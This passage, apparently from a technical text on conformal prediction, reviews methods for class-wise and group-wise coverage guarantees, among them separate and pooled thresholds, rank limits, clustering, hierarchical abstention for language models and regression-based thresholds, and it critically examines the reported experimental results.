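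When groups are defined by true label, much of the growth in prediction sets occurs on inputs from other classes. A looser threshold for "fraud" adds that label to the sets of suspicious but genuine payments, and there are many more genuine payments than frauds. A common class that had more coverage than it needed also gets a stricter threshold, so its label drops out of some sets. The average set can therefore grow less than one would expect from the rare class's gain in coverage, but the effect of recalibrating on the common class can be large.

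### The drug-screening datasets with separate thresholds

Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov recalibrated their random forests with one threshold per class on the four drug-screening datasets, again with a 90% target and ten random splits.

| Dataset | Rare-class coverage, shared threshold | Rare-class coverage, separate thresholds | Labels per set, shared | Labels per set, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
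| Enzyme blocking (BACE) | 89.4% | 89.3% | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Passage into the brain (BBBP) | 64.8% | 90.3% | 1.05 | 1.26 |
| Cellular stress (Tox21) | 38.9% | 89.4% | 1.12 | 1.49 |
| Trial toxicity (ClinTox) | 4.2% | 94.6% | 0.99 | 1.75 |

Separate thresholds fixed the rare class's coverage wherever it had failed, and they made almost no difference on BACE, whose classes are nearly balanced. On the brain-passage data, coverage of the common class fell from 98.1% to 89.6%, and overall coverage stayed close to 90%.

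There are only two labels, so an average set size of 1.75 is large. It means that at least 75% of the sets for the trial-toxicity data contain both labels and so give no usable answer. With the shared threshold, the classifier gave a single label for almost every compound, but it nearly always left out the toxic label when the compound was toxic.

The 94.6% coverage on that dataset is partly due to rounding. A quarter of the data contains about 28 toxic compounds. With 28 calibration examples, the rule picks the 27th smallest score, which gives an expected coverage of 27/29, or 93.1%.

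Calibrating each group separately improved rare-class coverage across models and scores. On the brain-passage data, separate thresholds raised coverage of the rare class from 63.3% to 90.9% for the graph network and from 72.4% to 90.1% for the pretrained language model. With APS scores, coverage rose from 74.6% to 89.1%, but the sets averaged 1.44 labels. In the same comparison, using one minus the probability as the score gave 90.0% coverage with an average of 1.23 labels per set.

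The researchers also tried splits in which the test molecules had core structures absent from training and calibration. Coverage rose from 61.3% to 94.1%. This is encouraging, but it doesn't follow from the guarantee, because these splits violate the exchangeability assumption by design.

To detect the problem in other datasets, Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov propose reporting how far the rare class's coverage falls below the target, which they call the minority coverage gap. With a shared threshold, the gap ranged from 0.6 points on BACE to 85.8 on ClinTox. Separate thresholds brought it within a point of zero on every dataset except ClinTox, where it was −4.6. The gap is easy to compute but noisy when the rare class is small. With 28 test compounds and a true coverage of 90%, chance alone moves the measured coverage by about six points in a typical split.

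### What the screening cost model leaves out

The same study estimates what the extra coverage is worth to a chemist. A set with both labels again counts as an abstention, which here sends the compound to the laboratory. The utility is

U = (right answers × 1) − (wrong answers × 5) − (compounds sent to the laboratory × 0.5).

The researchers applied the formula to 1,000 compounds that do not pass into the brain, the rare class:

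| Method | Right answers | Wrong answers | Sent to laboratory | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never abstain | 584 | 416 | 0 | −1,496 |
| Shared threshold | 491 | 349 | 160 | −1,337 |
| Separate thresholds | 773 | 97 | 130 | +220 |

The first row assumes that a classifier that had to answer for every compound would be as accurate as the shared-threshold classifier is on the compounds for which it gives an answer.

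Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov varied the utility penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 50 and the penalty for a laboratory test from 0.2 to 2. Separate thresholds always had the higher utility, by 540 to 12,942. But this would be true for any positive penalties, because separate thresholds gave more right answers, fewer wrong ones and fewer laboratory tests.

A more serious limitation is that the model leaves out the common class, where most of the answers are lost. The overall answer rate must have fallen from 95% to 74% or less, because an average of 1.26 labels means that at least 26% of the sets contain both labels, yet the paper describes the rate as barely changing. Only 13% of rare-class compounds got both labels, so the share among common-class compounds must have risen from about 2% to about 30%.

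Scoring both classes the same way reverses the conclusion. For 1,000 compounds in the dataset's own proportions, and assuming no empty sets, the utility falls from about +345 with a shared threshold to about −5 with separate ones. Separate thresholds give higher utility only if the penalty for a wrong answer about a rare-class compound is about 11 or more, a little over twice the penalty for a common-class one. That may well be true when the error is missing a toxic drug or a disease. But a developer who considers all errors equally bad has little reason to choose a per-class guarantee here.

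### Limiting a label's rank

With many classes, separate thresholds can produce prediction sets too large to use. Shi, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction for Class-wise Coverage via Augmented Label Rank Calibration*, added a second test to shrink them. A label y enters the set only if its score is at or below the threshold for class y and the classifier ranks it among the k_y most likely labels, where k_y is a limit specific to that class.

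To choose the limit, let ε be the share of class-y inputs for which the classifier ranks the true label below the top k. The method takes the smallest k for which ε is less than α. It then computes the score threshold with the stricter error limit α − ε. The set can miss the true label by failing either test, so

chance of a miss ≤ (α − ε) + ε = α.

Suppose the overall limit is 10%, and the true label of one class falls outside the top two for 12% of its inputs but outside the top three for only 4%. The rank limit is then 3, and the score threshold has to keep misses to the remaining 6%. This threshold lets in more labels than a 10% threshold would, but the rank limit still excludes any ranked fourth or lower. The minimum number of calibration examples also rises from 9 to 16.

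The rank test helps most with the APS score, which can exclude a likely label and include an unlikely one. Shi and colleagues give an example with a threshold of 0.85. A label ranked first with a probability of 0.9 can score 0.9 and be excluded from the set. For another input, the same label can rank fifth, score 0.8 and be included.

They tested the method on four image collections, after making some classes rarer in the training data but not in the calibration or test data. The table gives the average set size with APS scores when the training class sizes fell exponentially, with the smallest about a tenth of the largest. The middle column is for a method from Ding and colleagues that shares thresholds between similar classes.

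| Dataset | Labels available | Separate thresholds | Shared among similar classes | Separate thresholds with rank limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 51.0 | 37.6 | 22.0 |
| mini-ImageNet | 100 | 26.1 | 25.3 | 17.1 |
| Food-101 | 101 | 30.9 | 33.4 | 21.6 |

Across the imbalanced experiments, rank limits made the sets 24% smaller on average than those from the better of the other two methods, but there was no gain on CIFAR-10.

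How much rank limits shrink the sets depends heavily on the score. On the full ImageNet collection, with balanced classes, separate thresholds gave 102.0 labels per set with APS and 24.4 with one minus the probability. Rank limits reduced both to 6.5. On iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, one minus the probability gave 9.75 labels per set, and rank limits did not reduce that number. A developer should therefore try a different score before adding rank limits.

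The theorem guarantees coverage for each class only if ε is known, but the developer must estimate it from the same few examples. Shi and colleagues compensate by adding a margin of g/√n_y to the target coverage, where n_y is the number of calibration examples in the class. They choose g from 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 by checking how many classes fall short on the calibration data. For a class with 50 examples, the smallest margin raises a 90% target to 93.5%, and the largest would raise it above 100%. The other methods in the table also use these margins, so ordinary separate calibration at 90% would produce smaller sets than those shown.

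Tuning a margin on the calibration data is a heuristic that the proof does not cover. A developer can restore the exact guarantee by choosing the rank limits on other labelled data and giving any label beyond its limit the worst possible score. This defines another score function, so separate calibration applies without a margin. If a limit is too strict, the class's threshold rises to the worst score and its label is included in every prediction set.

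### Better scores and better training

Developers can improve the score or the classifier without losing the guarantee if they do so before calibration and without using the calibration data. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) modifies standard scores with an "energy" term computed from the classifier's raw outputs before they become probabilities. On Places365, a collection of scene photographs, this made the prediction sets from separate calibration smaller, and in most cases class coverage stayed as close to the target as before or moved slightly closer.

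Another approach is to train the classifier to produce small sets. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (Marani, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty to the training loss when a class's average set contains more than one label. Earlier methods used one penalty weight for all classes, which let the common classes dominate, so this method gives each class its own weight. After every pass through the training data, it measures set sizes on separate validation data, then raises the weight for classes whose sets are too large and lowers it for the others.

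Any coverage guarantee comes from the calibration after training, not from the penalty. The main experiments calibrated a single shared threshold, which guarantees only overall coverage. With one minus the probability as the score, class-adaptive training cut the average set from 8.3 labels to 3.0 on a version of CIFAR-100 with imbalanced training data. The average distance between a class's coverage and 90% fell from 6.9 percentage points to 4.5.

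To get a guarantee for each class, the developer has to calibrate the trained model separately by class. With this calibration, which Marani and colleagues also tested, class-adaptive training reduced the average set from 6.0 labels to 3.3 on the same CIFAR-100 data, and from 6.5 to 5.3 on an imbalanced version of ImageNet.

On imbalanced CIFAR-10, class coverage differed from 90% by an average of 4.9 points with separate thresholds and 4.4 points with a shared one. The result for separate thresholds is harder to explain, because each class had about 400 calibration images and 500 test images. If separate calibration was working as the theory predicts, chance should have produced a difference of less than two points. The smaller prediction sets are a reason to try the training method, but a developer should measure each class's coverage again before relying on it.

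## Sharing calibration data between small classes

When a rare class has too few calibration examples for its own threshold, a developer can calibrate it together with other classes. Suppose four rare intents have five calibration requests each. With a 10% error limit, separate conformal calibration needs at least nine requests per intent, so all four labels would enter every prediction set. The four intents together have 20 requests, which is enough to set a shared threshold at the 19th smallest score. The local-support barrier does not rule this out, because it applies only to methods that calibrate each group using only its own examples.

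The price is that the exact guarantee now belongs to the pool. If w_g is the share of the pool that belongs to class g, the bound for a group under an overall guarantee applies inside the pool as well:

R_g ≤ α / w_g.

If four equally common intents share a 10% error limit, any one of them can have an error rate of up to 40%. If ten share it, one can have an error rate of 100%. A shared limit can still be better than an overall guarantee, since a 10% overall limit allows an error rate of 100% on an intent with 1% of the traffic.

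If all the classes in a pool have the same distribution of true-label scores, each class gets the full guarantee, because it makes no difference which class a calibration score came from. Whether each class gets the full guarantee therefore depends largely on which classes the developer pools.

### Clustering classes with similar scores

Clustered conformal prediction, which Ding and colleagues introduced in their 2023 work on problems with many classes, looks for classes with similar scores. It has five steps:

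1. Split the calibration set at random into a clustering part and a calibration part.
2. In the clustering part, summarize each class by the scores below which 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of its examples fall, and add the 1 − α point if it is not already on the list.
3. Group the classes with similar summaries using k-means, an algorithm that assigns each item to the nearest of k centres. Weight each class by the square root of its number of examples, so that noisy summaries have less influence on the centres.
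4. In the calibration part, compute one conformal threshold from all the examples in a cluster and use it for every class in that cluster.
5. Put classes with too few examples for a summary in a "null" cluster, and give them a threshold computed from the whole calibration part.

The split in step 1 keeps the choice of clusters independent of the scores that set the thresholds, so each ordinary cluster has an exact guarantee of at least 1 − α coverage, averaged over its members.

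For single classes the guarantee is approximate. Ding and colleagues measure how much two classes differ by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. To find it, take any cutoff, compare the share of each class's scores at or below it, and record the largest difference over all cutoffs. If no two classes in a cluster are more than ε apart, their coverages at the shared threshold differ by at most ε, so

coverage of each class ≥ 1 − α − ε.

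With a 90% target and a distance ε of 5 percentage points, every class in the cluster has at least 85% coverage. But ε is unknown and hard to estimate from small classes. With ten examples, a 90% confidence band around a class's observed score distribution extends about 37 percentage points in each direction, so two classes with similar samples can still have very different true distributions.

On four image collections with 100 to 1,000 classes, Ding and colleagues found that clustering typically did better than both shared and separate thresholds on measures of class coverage and set size. In tests by Shi and colleagues, though, clustering did not always produce smaller sets than separate thresholds.

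Clustering helps the rarest classes least. With a 10% limit, a class needs nine examples in the clustering part to get a summary. If half of the data go to clustering, the class needs about 18 examples in total, twice the minimum for separate calibration. The method is therefore most useful for classes that have enough examples for their own thresholds, but whose thresholds would be noisy.

Classes in the null cluster have no exact guarantee, even as a group. A shared threshold reaches 90% overall coverage partly because common classes have more than 90%, and that surplus disappears once those classes get cluster thresholds. If the null classes make up 10% of the data and have 60% coverage, while the rest have exactly 90%, overall coverage is 87%.

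### Softer forms of sharing for long-tailed data

In a long-tailed dataset, a few classes are very common and most are rare. Training uses most of the examples from rare classes, so many of these classes have few or none left for calibration. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon proposed three methods for this situation.

Prevalence-adjusted softmax, the rescoring that more than halved the number of badly covered Pl@ntNet species, divides each class's probability by the class's frequency and keeps a single threshold for all classes. Suppose two diseases that make up 95% and 5% of cases produce identical scans. Given such a scan, the correct probabilities are also 95% and 5%, so the division gives 1 for both, and a shared threshold no longer favours the common disease.

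Ding, Fermanian and Salmon prove that, if the probabilities and frequencies are correct, a cutoff on this ratio gives the smallest average set size for a chosen level of macro-coverage. Macro-coverage is the average of the class coverages, with every class weighted equally. The method sets the cutoff by ordinary split conformal prediction, so the overall guarantee still holds, but macro-coverage has no guarantee. Even a guaranteed macro-coverage of 90% would allow prediction sets to miss 108 of the 1,081 species every time.

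Interp-Q, a simpler method, averages two thresholds:

threshold for class y = τ × (separate threshold for y) + (1 − τ) × (shared threshold).

The developer chooses τ between 0 and 1. With τ at 0.5, a shared threshold of 0.90 and a separate threshold of 0.98 give the class a threshold of 0.94. When a class has too few examples for a finite separate threshold, the method uses the maximum score of 1 instead, which would make the threshold in this example 0.95. Interp-Q did well in the researchers' experiments, but it has no coverage guarantee of any kind.

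Their third method, fuzzy classwise conformal prediction, sets each class's threshold using examples from other classes as well as its own, weighted by similarity. Suppose a species has four calibration photographs, each with a weight of 1, and the method adds 12 from a similar species, each with a weight of 0.5. The new photograph also has a weight of 1, and the method treats its unknown score as infinite. The total weight is 4 + 6 + 1 = 11, and the new photograph accounts for 9.1% of it. This is below the 10% limit, so the species gets a finite threshold, equal to the highest of the 16 calibration scores. If the method used only the species' own four photographs, the new one would account for 20% of the weight and the threshold would be infinite.

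A bandwidth setting controls how quickly the weights fall as classes become less similar. The result ranges from separate calibration at a very small bandwidth to a shared threshold at a very large one. A final recalibration step restores the overall guarantee. Exact coverage for a single species would still require the borrowed scores to have the same distribution as that species' own scores.

### Merging rare diagnoses in a disease hierarchy

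Medicine has hierarchies of related conditions, so a developer can choose pools without using calibration data. *Robust Conformal Prediction for Infrequent Classes* (Papaioannou, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) does this for hospital diagnoses. The method computes a separate threshold for each diagnosis with at least ten calibration patients, and for rarer diagnoses it uses a threshold computed from all the patients in the wider category.

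In their example, rheumatic chorea has three calibration patients. Its category also contains 17 patients who have rheumatic fever with heart involvement and 12 who have rheumatic mitral valve disease. With a 10% error limit, the category's threshold is the 30th smallest of the 32 scores. Only rheumatic chorea uses this threshold, because the other two diagnoses have enough patients to set their own. The two patients with scores above the threshold could both be among the three with chorea.

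The guarantee that Papaioannou and colleagues describe for the group would hold only if every diagnosis in the group used the group's threshold. Suppose 95% of a group's patients have a common diagnosis and the rest have a rare one. If the group's threshold covers 94% of patients with the common diagnosis and 14% of those with the rare one, average coverage is 90%. Giving the common diagnosis its own threshold, with 90% coverage, while the rare one stays at 14%, lowers the group's coverage to 86.2%. A developer could guarantee coverage for the rare diagnoses as a pool by choosing them in advance, for example by their frequency in the training data, and calibrating only on patients who have them.

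The researchers tested the method on intensive-care records from a hospital in Boston. A model predicted each patient's main diagnosis at discharge from their admission notes. Each test used 1,000 calibration patients and a 90% target, and was repeated 50 times. The researchers formed groups either by severity or by body system. The table gives macro-coverage, followed by the average number of labels per set.

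| Method | MIMIC-III, 356 diagnoses | MIMIC-IV, 423 diagnoses | MIMIC-IV, 1,054 diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared threshold | 55.1%, 12.0 | 66.6%, 17.0 | 61.7%, 27.9 |
| Clustered | 55.2%, 12.0 | 66.5%, 16.9 | 61.7%, 27.8 |
| Grouped by severity | 60.2%, 17.0 | 67.0%, 18.4 | 64.0%, 33.9 |
| Grouped by body system | 65.5%, 33.2 | 71.8%, 31.0 | 67.0%, 67.8 |
| Probabilities summed to 90%, no guarantee | 64.1%, 17.3 | 70.2%, 21.9 | 64.5%, 34.6 |

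Clustering matched the shared threshold because almost every diagnosis ended up in the null cluster. Grouping by body system gave the highest macro-coverage, but that coverage was still far below 90%, and the sets were two to three times as large as with the shared threshold.

Larger sets probably explain much of the gain. The method in the last row rescales the model's probabilities and adds diagnoses in order until their probabilities sum to 90%. It came within 2.5 points of the body-system groups on every dataset, and its sets were about half as large on two of the three. A fair test of the grouping would compare methods at equal set size.

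The gains went to the rare diagnoses, which had lower coverage. Diagnoses that appeared fewer than ten times in the calibration set averaged 78% to 83% coverage with body-system groups and 72% to 79% with a shared threshold. Diagnoses with at least ten patients had 92% to 93%.

Papaioannou and colleagues also report macro-coverage of only 24% to 39% for separate thresholds. Coverage is this low because their version of the method leaves a diagnosis out of every set if it has no calibration patients, whereas the standard method includes it in every set. On MIMIC-III, about 190 of the 356 diagnoses had no calibration patients in a typical run. The standard method would therefore have met the target, but with sets of at least 190 labels, which are too large for a doctor to use.

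### Predicting a threshold without calibration data

The methods above give a class with no calibration examples a default threshold. Predicted Class Correction, the method that Octadion and colleagues tested on 300 ImageNet classes with their calibration data removed, uses the classifier's final layer to estimate a threshold for each such class. It has three steps:

1. For every class with at least 25 calibration images, compute the difference between its own threshold and the shared one. Fit a regression that predicts this difference from measures of the class's final-layer weights and from its frequency.
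2. Predict the difference for every class, including those without data, and multiply it by a shrinkage factor λ. Choose the λ that gives the best coverage for the worst class among those with data.
3. Add one constant to all the thresholds so that overall coverage returns to the target.

Shrinkage is essential because the worst class's coverage depends on the largest prediction error, not the average one. The best λ was about 0.1. At full strength (λ = 1), the worst class's coverage was 58 points lower.

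If step 3 uses calibration examples that the earlier steps did not, the overall guarantee holds for the population of classes that supplied data. Without further assumptions, a class with no data has guaranteed coverage only if every set includes its label.

The regression's 5.8-point gain for the worst class has a 95% confidence interval from 0.6 to 11.0 points. An ideal correction based on the test labels gained 14.0 points. Of eight existing methods, six changed nothing and the best gained 1.6 points. But simply clustering the classes by the same weight-based descriptors gained 5.4 points, which could not be distinguished from the regression's gain in this experiment. The useful information seems to be in the descriptors, whichever way a developer uses them.

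The comparison held the average set size fixed, so raising coverage in some classes lowered it in others. In one split, 11% of the classes gained coverage, while 43% lost an average of 0.4 points.

A more serious limitation is that the 300 classes lacked only calibration images and had plenty of training images, so they were not really rare. When Octadion and colleagues altered the weights of these classes to resemble those of rare Pl@ntNet species, the 5.8-point gain became a 1.4-point loss.

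### When the test set is too small to show a gain

Predicted Class Correction at first seemed to fail on Pl@ntNet-300K and iNaturalist-2018. The median class has three held-out images in Pl@ntNet-300K and two in iNaturalist-2018, compared with about 1,168 in the ImageNet experiment. To test whether the number of images mattered, Octadion and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with fewer evaluation images per class. The gain shrank steadily, and with 35 images or fewer they could no longer distinguish it from zero.

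The measured gain from the ideal correction also shrank. According to the paper's summary, even this correction shows no improvement below about 35 images, but in the detailed results the gain reaches zero at three images. Either way, a null result on such small classes is weak evidence about the method being tested.

Chance has a large effect on the lowest measured coverage among many classes with few test images each. Suppose 300 classes all have a true coverage of exactly 90%, with 35 test images each. About 85% of the time, at least one class will have a measured coverage of 74% or less. With three images each, at least one will almost certainly have a measured coverage of 33% or less. A method that improves the true coverage of the hardest class can hardly change these figures.

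In an analysis of only the 98 Pl@ntNet species with at least 75 evaluation images, the worst class gained 1.9 points (interval 1.0 to 2.8). These are less than a tenth of the species and exclude the rarest. There was still no gain on iNaturalist-2018, because the regression predicted the differences badly and the method set λ to 0, which leaves the shared threshold unchanged.

### A tree of groups for language models

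Salem and colleagues apply pooling to language models that may abstain. They arrange groups of questions in a tree. The root contains all questions, the next level divides them by subject, and the leaves divide each subject by difficulty. Each group, or node, can have its own confidence threshold.

A node qualifies if the exact binomial bound on its accepted error is within the limit. The method divides δ equally among the nodes, so with δ at 5% and five nodes, each gets 1%. At a 10% error limit, a node needs at least 44 answered calibration questions to qualify, even if every answer is correct.

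A new question starts at its leaf. If the leaf has a certified threshold and the model is confident enough to meet it, the model answers. Otherwise the question moves up to the parent and then, if needed, to the root. If the model's confidence is also too low at the root, it abstains.

This routing changes which questions a parent receives. Suppose the model gets 24 of a subject's 300 calibration questions wrong, an error rate of 8%. The leaves answer 200 of these questions with only 4 errors. If the parent answered the remaining 100, it would make 20 errors, a rate of 20%, so a threshold calibrated on all 300 would be too lenient for the parent. Salem and colleagues therefore work from the leaves upwards and calibrate each parent only on the questions its descendants leave unanswered, which they call residual calibration.

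The guarantee for a node covers only the answers given at that node. A group too small to have its own threshold falls back to its parent and gets only the parent's guarantee, which holds on average across all the groups whose questions go there.

Even a group with a certified threshold can exceed the limit, because the parent may answer questions that the leaf rejected. Suppose a medicine leaf answers 100 questions with 5 errors. The parent answers 200 leftover questions with 20 errors, and 40 of those questions and 16 of the errors are from medicine. The leaf has an error rate of 5% and the parent 10%, so both are within the limit. But the model got 21 of 140 medicine questions wrong, which is 15%. To guarantee the overall error rate for medicine, the model would have to abstain on the questions that a certified leaf rejects.

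Residual calibration also raises a problem of data reuse, since the same examples determine which questions reach a parent and what threshold the parent gets. One version of the method avoids this by using separate calibration data for each level of the tree. On the science questions described below, it lowered the answer rate by 0.6 to 5.5 percentage points, depending on the model. The version in the main experiments reuses the data, and its failure probability rises to

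δ + (number of nodes) × ε,

where ε is the chance that including the new question in the calibration would change the decision to answer it. Salem and colleagues estimate that ε is below 1% on average. With five nodes, an ε of 1% doubles the failure probability from 5% to 10%. Their highest estimate was 34%, at which the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

### Results on ARC

The main experiment used ARC Challenge, which has 1,172 multiple-choice science questions from school tests. Salem and colleagues split the questions into calibration and test halves 500 times, with an error limit of 10% and a failure probability of 5%. A violation is a split in which the error rate among all answered test questions exceeds 10%.

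| Model | Answer rate, overall threshold | Answer rate, tree | Violations, overall threshold | Violations, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 47.8% | 11.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 47.5% | 9.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 8.4% | 9.4% | 3.0% |

For Qwen3-4B, the average error among answered questions fell from 7.0% to 1.8%, far lower than the limit required. The model's answer rate fell by 37.1 percentage points, 10.6 of them because δ was divided among the nodes. Without that division, the model answered 58.4% of the questions, still with no violations.

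The tree's benefit comes mostly from answering fewer questions. Salem and colleagues compared the error in each difficulty group under the tree and under a single threshold adjusted to give the same answer rate. For Qwen3-4B, the worst group's error exceeded 10% in 1.0% of splits under either method. For Llama-3.1-8B, it did so in 2.2% of splits with the tree and 2.0% with the single threshold, and for Gemma-3-4B in 2.4% with both. With the ordinary overall threshold, which answers many more questions, the worst group's error exceeded 10% in 70% to 96% of splits across the models and question mixes they tried. However, the tree finds a cautious setting automatically, whereas the matched threshold required knowing the tree's answer rate.

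ARC is also a weak test of per-group control. The data had no subject labels, so the researchers grouped questions as easy, medium or hard by the model's own confidence. Each group was therefore a range of the same score that the thresholds apply to. Separate thresholds would have more to correct with groups such as medicine and law, where the same confidence can mean different error rates.

In another experiment, the researchers raised the minimum group size to 200 calibration questions. All three difficulty groups dropped out of the tree, and their questions fell back to the parent. Qwen3-4B's answer rate returned to 83.0% and its violations to 5.4%, close to the results for an overall threshold.

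On MMLU-Pro, a harder test with many subjects, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B were wrong more than half the time and answered essentially no questions. With the tree, Llama-3.1-8B answered about 2.7% of the questions, and its worst group still exceeded the limit by an average of 1.4 points.

### Why the overall threshold had 11% violations

With δ at 5%, at most 5% of calibration sets should produce an overall threshold that breaks the limit. A loose bound makes failures rarer, so it cannot have caused the 11% failure rate, although Salem and colleagues attribute that rate to a loose binomial bound on only 586 calibration questions.

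One likely cause is how the procedure searches for a threshold. It tests 100 thresholds, giving each test the full δ, and keeps the loosest one that passes. It does not correct for the number of tests or stop at the first failure. Every node in the tree uses this search, so dividing δ by the number of nodes still leaves the number of thresholds uncorrected. The proofs of the tree's guarantee do not account for this. Fixed sequence testing within each node would fix the problem without dividing δ any further.

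Noise in the test results also contributes. The guarantee limits a threshold's true error rate, but the experiment counts violations using the error measured on the test half. Qwen3-4B answers about 500 questions on that half, so chance often moves the measured error by a percentage point or more. For example, another method in the same table had no guarantee and answered about 90% of the questions. Its average error was 8.7%, but its measured error exceeded the 10% limit in 14.2% of splits.

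The two halves also come from the same fixed set of questions, so an unusually easy calibration half leaves an unusually hard test half. Suppose a single threshold, chosen in advance, lets the classifier answer 85% of the questions with an error rate just under 9% over the whole set. By a rough calculation, that threshold would pass calibration and then exceed 10% error on the test half in about one split in ten, which is close to the observed 11% even though it involves no search.

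The 11% violation rate therefore doesn't establish the overall threshold's true failure probability. Noise could account for most of the violations, and the experiment can't show how many the uncorrected search added. Testing each chosen threshold on a large set of fresh questions would separate the two effects. The tree's violation rate of zero is less sensitive to both problems because its average error was far below the limit.

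### Borrowing from another dataset

A developer can also use calibration data from a different task. Basu had 549 calibration requests for the eight-intent assistant but only 134 for the 20-intent one. Transfer-Informed Betting uses error rates from the larger dataset to tighten the bound for the smaller one.

The method builds on a way of testing error rates by betting. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on each calibration request in turn. To test whether the joint error rate is m, the gambler bets that mistakes are rarer than that. Each request multiplies the gambler's wealth by

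1 + b × (m − X),

where X is 1 if the assistant answers wrongly and 0 otherwise, and b is the size of the bet, at most one half. If the true error rate is m, every bet is fair, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches $10 is at most 10%. Reaching $10 is therefore evidence against m at a failure probability of 10%. The upper bound on the error rate is the largest m that the bets fail to rule out.

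The gambler has to choose each bet before seeing the next outcome, so a good early guess at the error rate helps. The standard version starts from a guess of 50% and takes roughly 20 requests to correct it. Basu's version starts from the larger dataset's error rate at the same threshold. After t requests, this starting guess has a weight of 50/(50 + t), and the new data have the remaining weight.

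The bound is valid even if the two datasets have nothing in common, because fair bets stay fair whatever their size. A misleading source only makes the bound looser. For the bound to be valid, the calibration requests must be independent draws from the population the assistant will serve, the developer must fix the source figures and their weight in advance, and the search over thresholds must follow a fixed order. For sharing to tighten the bound, the two datasets must also have similar error rates at the same threshold. That was doubtful here at loose thresholds, because the classifier was wrong on about 9% of requests in the larger dataset and 44% in the smaller one.

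Because the guarantee doesn't depend on the source, the source cannot replace calibration data. A 10% limit still requires at least 22 error-free examples. Basu's version caps bets at one half, so a correct answer multiplies the wealth by at most 1.05, and reaching $10 takes at least 48 requests. The largest of the 20 intents has only 16 requests, so Basu bounds the joint error for all 20, which leaves individual intents without a guarantee.

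Basu also tried a PAC-Bayes bound, which treats the source's error rates as a prior guess and adds a penalty when the new data depart from it. With a 1% limit, it approved a threshold at which the assistant answered 3.4% of requests, while the betting method approved no threshold. However, the PAC-Bayes result is not a valid guarantee. An assistant whose joint error is just above 1% has a 26% chance of making no mistakes on 134 requests, so a method that accepts such a record can fail more often than the 10% that δ allows.

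The gains from Transfer-Informed Betting were small. At a 5% limit, the assistant answered 6.9% of the 146 test requests with the borrowed start and 5.5% without it, or about 10 requests instead of 8. The limit is on joint error, the share of all requests that are answered wrongly, so at a 6.9% answer rate it would allow up to 72% of the answers to be wrong. The borrowed start made no difference at limits of 10%, 15% or 20%. At 10%, the assistant answered 18.5% of requests with or without it.

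## Overlapping groups and the limits of finer guarantees

A bank customer who is over 65 may write in Spanish to report fraud, which puts the request in three groups. Separate calibration does not cover this case because it requires groups that do not overlap. A developer could treat every combination of memberships as a separate group, but m overlapping groups have up to 2^m combinations. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 combinations, so 10,000 calibration requests would leave about ten per combination on average. Conformal calibration requires at least nine requests per group for a 10% error limit, and many combinations would have fewer.

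Barber and colleagues proposed a simpler rule, which calibrates each group separately and gives each input the most cautious threshold among its groups. If the threshold is 0.70 for Spanish and 0.85 for customers over 65, a Spanish speaker over 65 gets 0.85. Every group keeps its guarantee, because no member gets a lower threshold than the group's own. But the prediction sets are larger than necessary. Jung, Noarov and colleagues point out in *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022) that this rule systematically gives more coverage than the target.

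### Fitting the threshold by regression

Jung and colleagues instead fit one adjustment for each group and add up the adjustments that apply:

threshold for input x = base + sum of the adjustments for the groups that contain x.

If the base threshold is 0.60 and the adjustments are 0.08 for Spanish and 0.05 for customers over 65, a customer in both groups gets a threshold of 0.73. Twenty groups need only twenty adjustments, even though they can combine in more than a million ways.

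The method, called BatchGCP, chooses the adjustments that minimize the pinball loss, a standard tool for estimating quantiles. For a true-label score s and a threshold t, the loss is

(1 − α)(s − t) if s is above t, and α(t − s) otherwise.

Suppose the error limit is 10% and the calibration set contains 200 Spanish requests. Raising the Spanish adjustment by a tiny step adds 0.1 times the step to the loss for each covered request and subtracts 0.9 times the step for each missed one. The loss is lowest when these changes balance, which happens when 180 requests are covered and 20 are missed (180 × 0.1 = 20 × 0.9). So 90% of the Spanish requests are covered, apart from a small error due to scores exactly on the threshold. The same argument works for customers over 65, however much the two groups overlap, because each group has its own adjustment.

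This balance holds on the calibration data. On new data, coverage can be lower because the regression has adapted to the calibration scores, and the problem grows with the number of groups. With probability at least 1 − δ, BatchGCP's coverage in a group with share p_g is within a margin of the target. The margin is proportional to

((ln(1/δ) + m ln n) / (n × p_g²))^(1/4).

Halving the margin takes roughly 16 times as many examples because of the fourth root. The proof also assumes that the scores are spread out smoothly, which a developer can ensure by adding a little random noise.

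### Including the new input in the fit

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, tested this kind of regression in simulations. Its coverage was noticeably too low when there was one adjustment for every 10 or 20 calibration examples. They fixed this by including the new input in the regression, much as split conformal prediction ranks the new score together with the old ones. For each candidate label, their method

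1. adds the new input to the calibration data, with that label's score;
2. refits the regression on all n + 1 examples;
3. includes the label if its score is at or below the refitted threshold for the new input.

When the candidate is the true label, the regression treats the new example exactly like the others. Because the examples are exchangeable, the balance between hits and misses in each group also applies to the new example. If the only group is the whole population, the method reduces to split conformal prediction.

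For every group, the guarantee is

1 − α ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − α + m / ((n + 1) × p_g).

The lower bound holds for any distribution and any pattern of overlap, provided the examples are independent draws from one population. The upper bound also requires continuous scores. Since (n + 1) × p_g is about n_g, the number of calibration examples in the group, the excess coverage is at most about m/n_g. With 20 groups, coverage for a group with 500 examples is at most about 4 points above the target. For a group with 50 examples the bound is 40 points, which is uninformative when the target is 90%, because coverage can't exceed the target by more than 10 points. The lower bound still holds when groups are added, but the sets can become larger. If there are as many adjustments as examples, the regression can fit every score exactly, and every label enters every set.

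This guarantee holds in expectation, so an unlucky calibration set can still leave a group's coverage below the target. BatchGCP's guarantee holds with high confidence, but it allows coverage to fall above or below the target by a margin that shrinks much more slowly as the calibration set grows.

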